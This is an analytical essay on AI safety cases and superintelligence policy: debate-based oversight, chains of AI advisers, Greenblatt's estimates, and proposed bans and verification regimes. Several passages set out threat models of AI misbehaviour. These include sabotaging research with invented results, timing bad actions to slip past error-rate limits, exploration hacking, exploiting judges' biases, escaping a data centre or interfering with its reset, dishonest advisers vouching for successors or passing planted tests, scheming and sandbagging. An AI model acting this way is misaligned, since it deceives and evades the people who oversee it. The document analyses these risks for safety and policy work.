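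Experiments on debate have had mixed results. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this improvement had not carried over to tests in which debaters and judges had much the same information. This is worrying because a superintelligence's main advantage over its judges would be better reasoning, and showing the judges more documents would not remove that advantage.

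The choice of judge also matters. Training takes far more judgments than people can make, so Buhl and colleagues would use a model that imitates human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people, especially those who were unsure at the start. When weaker language models judged, the effect ranged from a significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to AI judges, but on the narrower task of deciding whether a stronger model's answer deserves a reward during training. It cites a study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate worked best at a given difference in skill, but all four methods worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

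### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case based on debate for a slightly superhuman system that does research inside an AI company. One copy advises the staff and cannot run any code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The staff then reset the data centre. The main danger the sketch examines is sabotage, such as a paper with invented results.

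The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When both play that well, the system is wrong in no more than a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because the developer continues to judge the system's work by debate and retrain it.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim is partly arithmetic. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a session, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If bad actions occur at random, the chance of ten or more in one session is about 1 in 9 million. If 1% are bad, the chance is more than half. A regulator would therefore need very good evidence for the rate of bad actions.

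A system that wanted to cause harm would not make its errors at random. If 1,000 sessions contain a million actions, a 0.1% error rate allows 1,000 bad ones. The system could sabotage 100 sessions with ten bad actions each and behave perfectly in the other 900. Resetting the data centre makes this harder because it stops each copy of the system from leaving messages for the next. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the copies might coordinate without communicating, since they are all the same system.

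The case also depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The system tries all its best arguments during training | It holds some back so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking |
| Debaters can expose false arguments | A dishonest debater uses an argument whose flaw neither side can find with the computing power it has |
| Small changes in the debaters' probability estimates do not change the answer | The method gives no answer to many questions, which is safe but not useful |
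| Human judges make few systematic errors | Debaters learn to exploit biases that the judges share |
| A few bad actions cannot do great harm | One action is enough, such as an escape from the data centre |
| The data centre is secure, and the company follows the procedure | The system interferes with the reset, or staff stop retraining it |
| The system is only slightly superhuman | A much more capable system manipulates its own training |

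Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get a robust guarantee against exploration hacking, and call this a major gap. They are more hopeful that a new form of debate can address hidden flaws. One system breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The rewards are meant to make an argument with a hidden flaw a losing strategy. They also expect that good human judgment will be among the hardest things to secure. Some sound research decisions rest on experience that nobody can spell out step by step, so even an honest debater might be unable to defend them.

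They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They say it also fails where a few errors could be catastrophic, which probably includes the most dangerous superhuman systems. It could still support a smaller decision, such as letting an early AGI do safety research under tight restrictions. Feakins and colleagues criticise many AI safety cases for justifying a system only once it is finished. This argument avoids that fault because most of its evidence would concern how the developer trains the system, and the developer would keep collecting evidence while the system was in use.

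### Who vouches for the first adviser?

A regulator could also ask trusted AI advisers whether a superintelligence was safe. Clymer and colleagues think it should be easy to check whether such advisers are competent, by watching how well they do AI research and how often their predictions come true. These checks would not establish honesty, because an adviser might give excellent advice for a year and then lie to get a particular system approved. The developer would therefore need a full argument that the advisers are trustworthy, which would have to address the possibility that they, like any other model, recognise when they are being tested or have hidden aims.

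This plan is attractive because people would have to judge only a system near their own level. If they could build a system as competent and trustworthy as they are at AI research, it could examine a slightly stronger one, which could examine the next, and so on up to a superintelligence. But every step has to succeed. With ten steps, each 99% likely to succeed, the whole chain has about a 90% chance of success. To raise that to 99.9%, each step would have to be 99.99% reliable.

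Even these figures assume that failures are independent. But a dishonest adviser could approve a dishonest successor, and the regulator would then receive favourable reports from systems that shared the same fault. Using advisers from rival companies would help only a little, because companies train their models in similar ways on similar data. Planting flaws for the advisers to find would be a fair test of their competence, but a dishonest adviser that recognised the test would have every reason to pass it.

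People trust a weather forecaster who has been right about rain a thousand times. No adviser could have a similar track record of predicting whether a superintelligence will be safe, because no one has yet seen how one turns out.

### Greenblatt's doubts

Ryan Greenblatt, who objects to writing safety cases, argued in 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce convincing ones in time. He defined a "high-assurance" safety case as a thorough, auditable argument that the risk of existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps under 0.25% over the company's whole lifetime. He saw a less than 20% chance that companies would make such a case if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts. Such AI is close to superintelligence on Morris and colleagues' scale.

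One obstacle is that a company would need to protect the model from theft by the world's most capable intelligence agencies, even in their highest-priority operations. Greenblatt thought no AI company was likely to manage this within four years.

The other main obstacle is scheming. Even if the tests, the experiments on deliberately misaligned models and the system's design all looked favourable, which Greenblatt considered unlikely, he might put the chance of scheming at around 3%. To reach 0.25%, the company would have to cut the risk about twelvefold, for example by showing that its monitoring would stop a scheming model. He gave a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction through such measures and remain competitive.

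AI systems could speed up this safety work. Greenblatt's optimistic estimate is that they would add about six years' worth of research before the more dangerous system arrived. But about five of those years would come from systems that already did research ten times as fast as people, and the company would first have to show that those systems were not sabotaging the work.

These numbers are one researcher's guesses about what companies would achieve in a hurry. Greenblatt did not claim that such a safety case is impossible in principle, and he thought a case for a 5% risk would be more feasible. His argument is still a problem for anyone who expects regulation by safety case to permit superintelligence soon, because 0.25% is a lenient target, 250 times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested for widespread loss of control.

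He also expected companies to continue without a high-assurance case, since they would lose their place at the frontier if they stopped for years. He thought a company that was notably more careful than its rivals was often right to continue, because it could use its systems to reduce the danger from the others. A law that bound every developer would remove much of this competitive pressure, but the evidence would be just as hard to produce.

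### Is containment mathematically impossible?

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued more broadly in 2021 that no program can reliably contain every possible superintelligence. Suppose a checker could correctly tell whether running any given program would harm people. Now take a harmless program that searches for a number with some rare property, and add an instruction to do something harmful when the search ends. The new program harms people only if the search ends, so the checker would also reveal whether it ever does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will end, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

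This is correct, but it doesn't rule out an assurance report, because the result only rules out a checker that works on every program, and a report concerns one system. Nobody can write a program that decides whether *any* given program will stop, but it is easy to prove that a program that counts to ten and then exits will stop. A regulator could require developers to build systems in a way that allows a proof, and refuse the rest. Some of the refused systems would be safe, but the regulator can accept that.

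The harder problem is that developers do not build their most capable models this way. A proof about a trained model may exist but be far too hard for anyone to find, even if people could agree on what to prove. If the system could write its own successors, the proof would have to cover those too. These practical difficulties are a much better reason for doubt than the theorem.

### What would lift a ban

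Several groups have concluded that governments should prohibit superintelligence, at least for now. They differ on what would make it acceptable to build.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. An assurance report could help meet the scientific condition, but it would have to persuade many more people than one regulator. In a 2023 survey, 38% of the researchers who responded thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

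No report could meet the condition of public support by itself. People might accept that a superintelligence would not kill anyone and still not want it to run their economy. The statement does not say how to measure consensus or support. A government could use a survey of scientists and a referendum, but it would have to set the required majorities in advance to stop either side from changing them later.

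Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a much more detailed plan. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards it, while people kept using existing AI:

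- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. This is a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and a quarter of what Scher and colleagues estimate DeepSeek used to train its R1 model.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- The coalition would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

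The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cheater would have to assemble a much larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find. But better training methods would make small runs more dangerous over time, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. They expect thresholds to change as negotiators learn more.

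The halt would last, potentially for decades, until AI development can proceed "without these risks". No report could show zero risk, so the coalition would have to decide how much risk to accept. Scher and colleagues reject a 10% chance of extinction and point out that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely, which suggests a very strict standard. They also think that nobody, including regulators, currently knows how to align such systems. If they are right, a licensing authority could not reliably tell a good report from a bad one.

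The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further, because it would make the prohibition permanent. Congress would have to change the law before anyone could build a superintelligence, however good the developer's evidence was. According to the summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the rules could face the "corporate death penalty". Under the summary's definition, all this would apply to AGI too.

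Under the bill, a report could still help justify building other advanced systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop immediately and could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call.

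The end of this pause would depend on hiring and rule-making, which have little to do with whether the evidence about AI has improved. The pause could last for years if Congress underfunded the department, or end with untested rules if officials hurried. The sponsors could fix this by requiring the department to show that its reviewers can detect flaws planted in a test model before it approves any real one.

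### How people received the bill

Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress but had support from several employees of leading AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support shows that some people inside these companies are worried, but not whether most of their colleagues are.

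Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". President Trump, speaking at the United Nations that week, described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

### Prohibition or conditional permission

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst risks remain speculative. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) recommends incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead of a ban.

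This is a serious objection because people could die as a result of a delay. But the benefits that ITIF calls tangible come from existing AI, which Scher and colleagues would let people keep using. The benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its dangers. Incident monitoring also suits today's models better than a superintelligence, whose first serious incident might be irreversible.

Critics also commonly complain about vague definitions, and the Act's definition of superintelligence is vague. Limits on computing, like MIRI's, give developers a much clearer stopping point, but they would also prohibit many harmless models.

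Under conditional permission, building superintelligence would be illegal unless the developer's report met a strict standard. As long as no report could meet it, the effect would be the same as a ban. If researchers later found a convincing way to show that a system was safe, a developer could apply without waiting for Congress to repeal a ban. Companies would therefore have more reason to pay for that research than they would under a ban.

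The case for an outright ban is that a permission system will sometimes make mistakes, and a single mistake could be catastrophic. If reviewers wrongly approved only 2% of dangerous systems and companies submitted 50 of them, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 64%. Companies could keep revising a rejected report until it passed, and firms that had already spent billions would put pressure on officials. A ban also takes less judgment to enforce, because an inspector only has to show that a company exceeded a limit.

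Congress can repeal a "permanent" ban, so the choice is partly about who should have the power to end it. The decision affects everyone, so it makes sense to leave it to elected legislators. A sensible compromise would require both a favourable technical judgment and a new vote, so that neither the regulator nor the legislature could act alone to permit a superintelligence. Developers using today's methods could not write a report that would earn a favourable technical judgment.

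### Rivalry with China and verification between states

ITIF's strongest objection is that China will not stop just because the United States does. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause worldwide, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Falling behind would matter less if superintelligence was uncontrollable, since the winner could not control it either, but governments that doubt this danger have a strong reason to keep going.

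The Act would direct American officials to seek international agreements, and Casar told reporters that some critics opposed a mandatory pause without such an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They also list serious drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian power, though they think the present course creates more.

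An agreement also depends on whether states can catch each other cheating. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from Oxford and published in July 2025, looked at several kinds of agreement and asked whether states could verify them:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
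| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A halt to superintelligence would depend mostly on regulating data centres. One scheme would fit them with simple, specialised verification hardware and process the sensitive records in a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. That centre would reveal only whether a state had kept to the rules. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could spread training across many small sites, better methods kept reducing the number of chips they needed, and armies and intelligence agencies used AI for secret work. Their conclusion is therefore more encouraging than if they had assumed everyone would cooperate.

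But five years is a long time at the present pace of AI development. Scher and colleagues would start sooner by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which is simpler but much more intrusive. Aaron Scher contributed to both proposals, so they are not fully independent. Weapons are a weak point in both, since few armies will let a rival examine the software in their drones.

Counting computations is also much easier than judging safety. If a treaty allowed a country to build superintelligence once it had a sound assurance report, its rivals would have to trust tests on a secret model, and Harack and colleagues list sandbagging as an open challenge in evaluating models. Each government would have reason to suspect that the others had approved weak reports to get ahead. A treaty could avoid this by barring every country from proceeding until assessors from all the main powers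 had examined the same system and agreed that it was safe.
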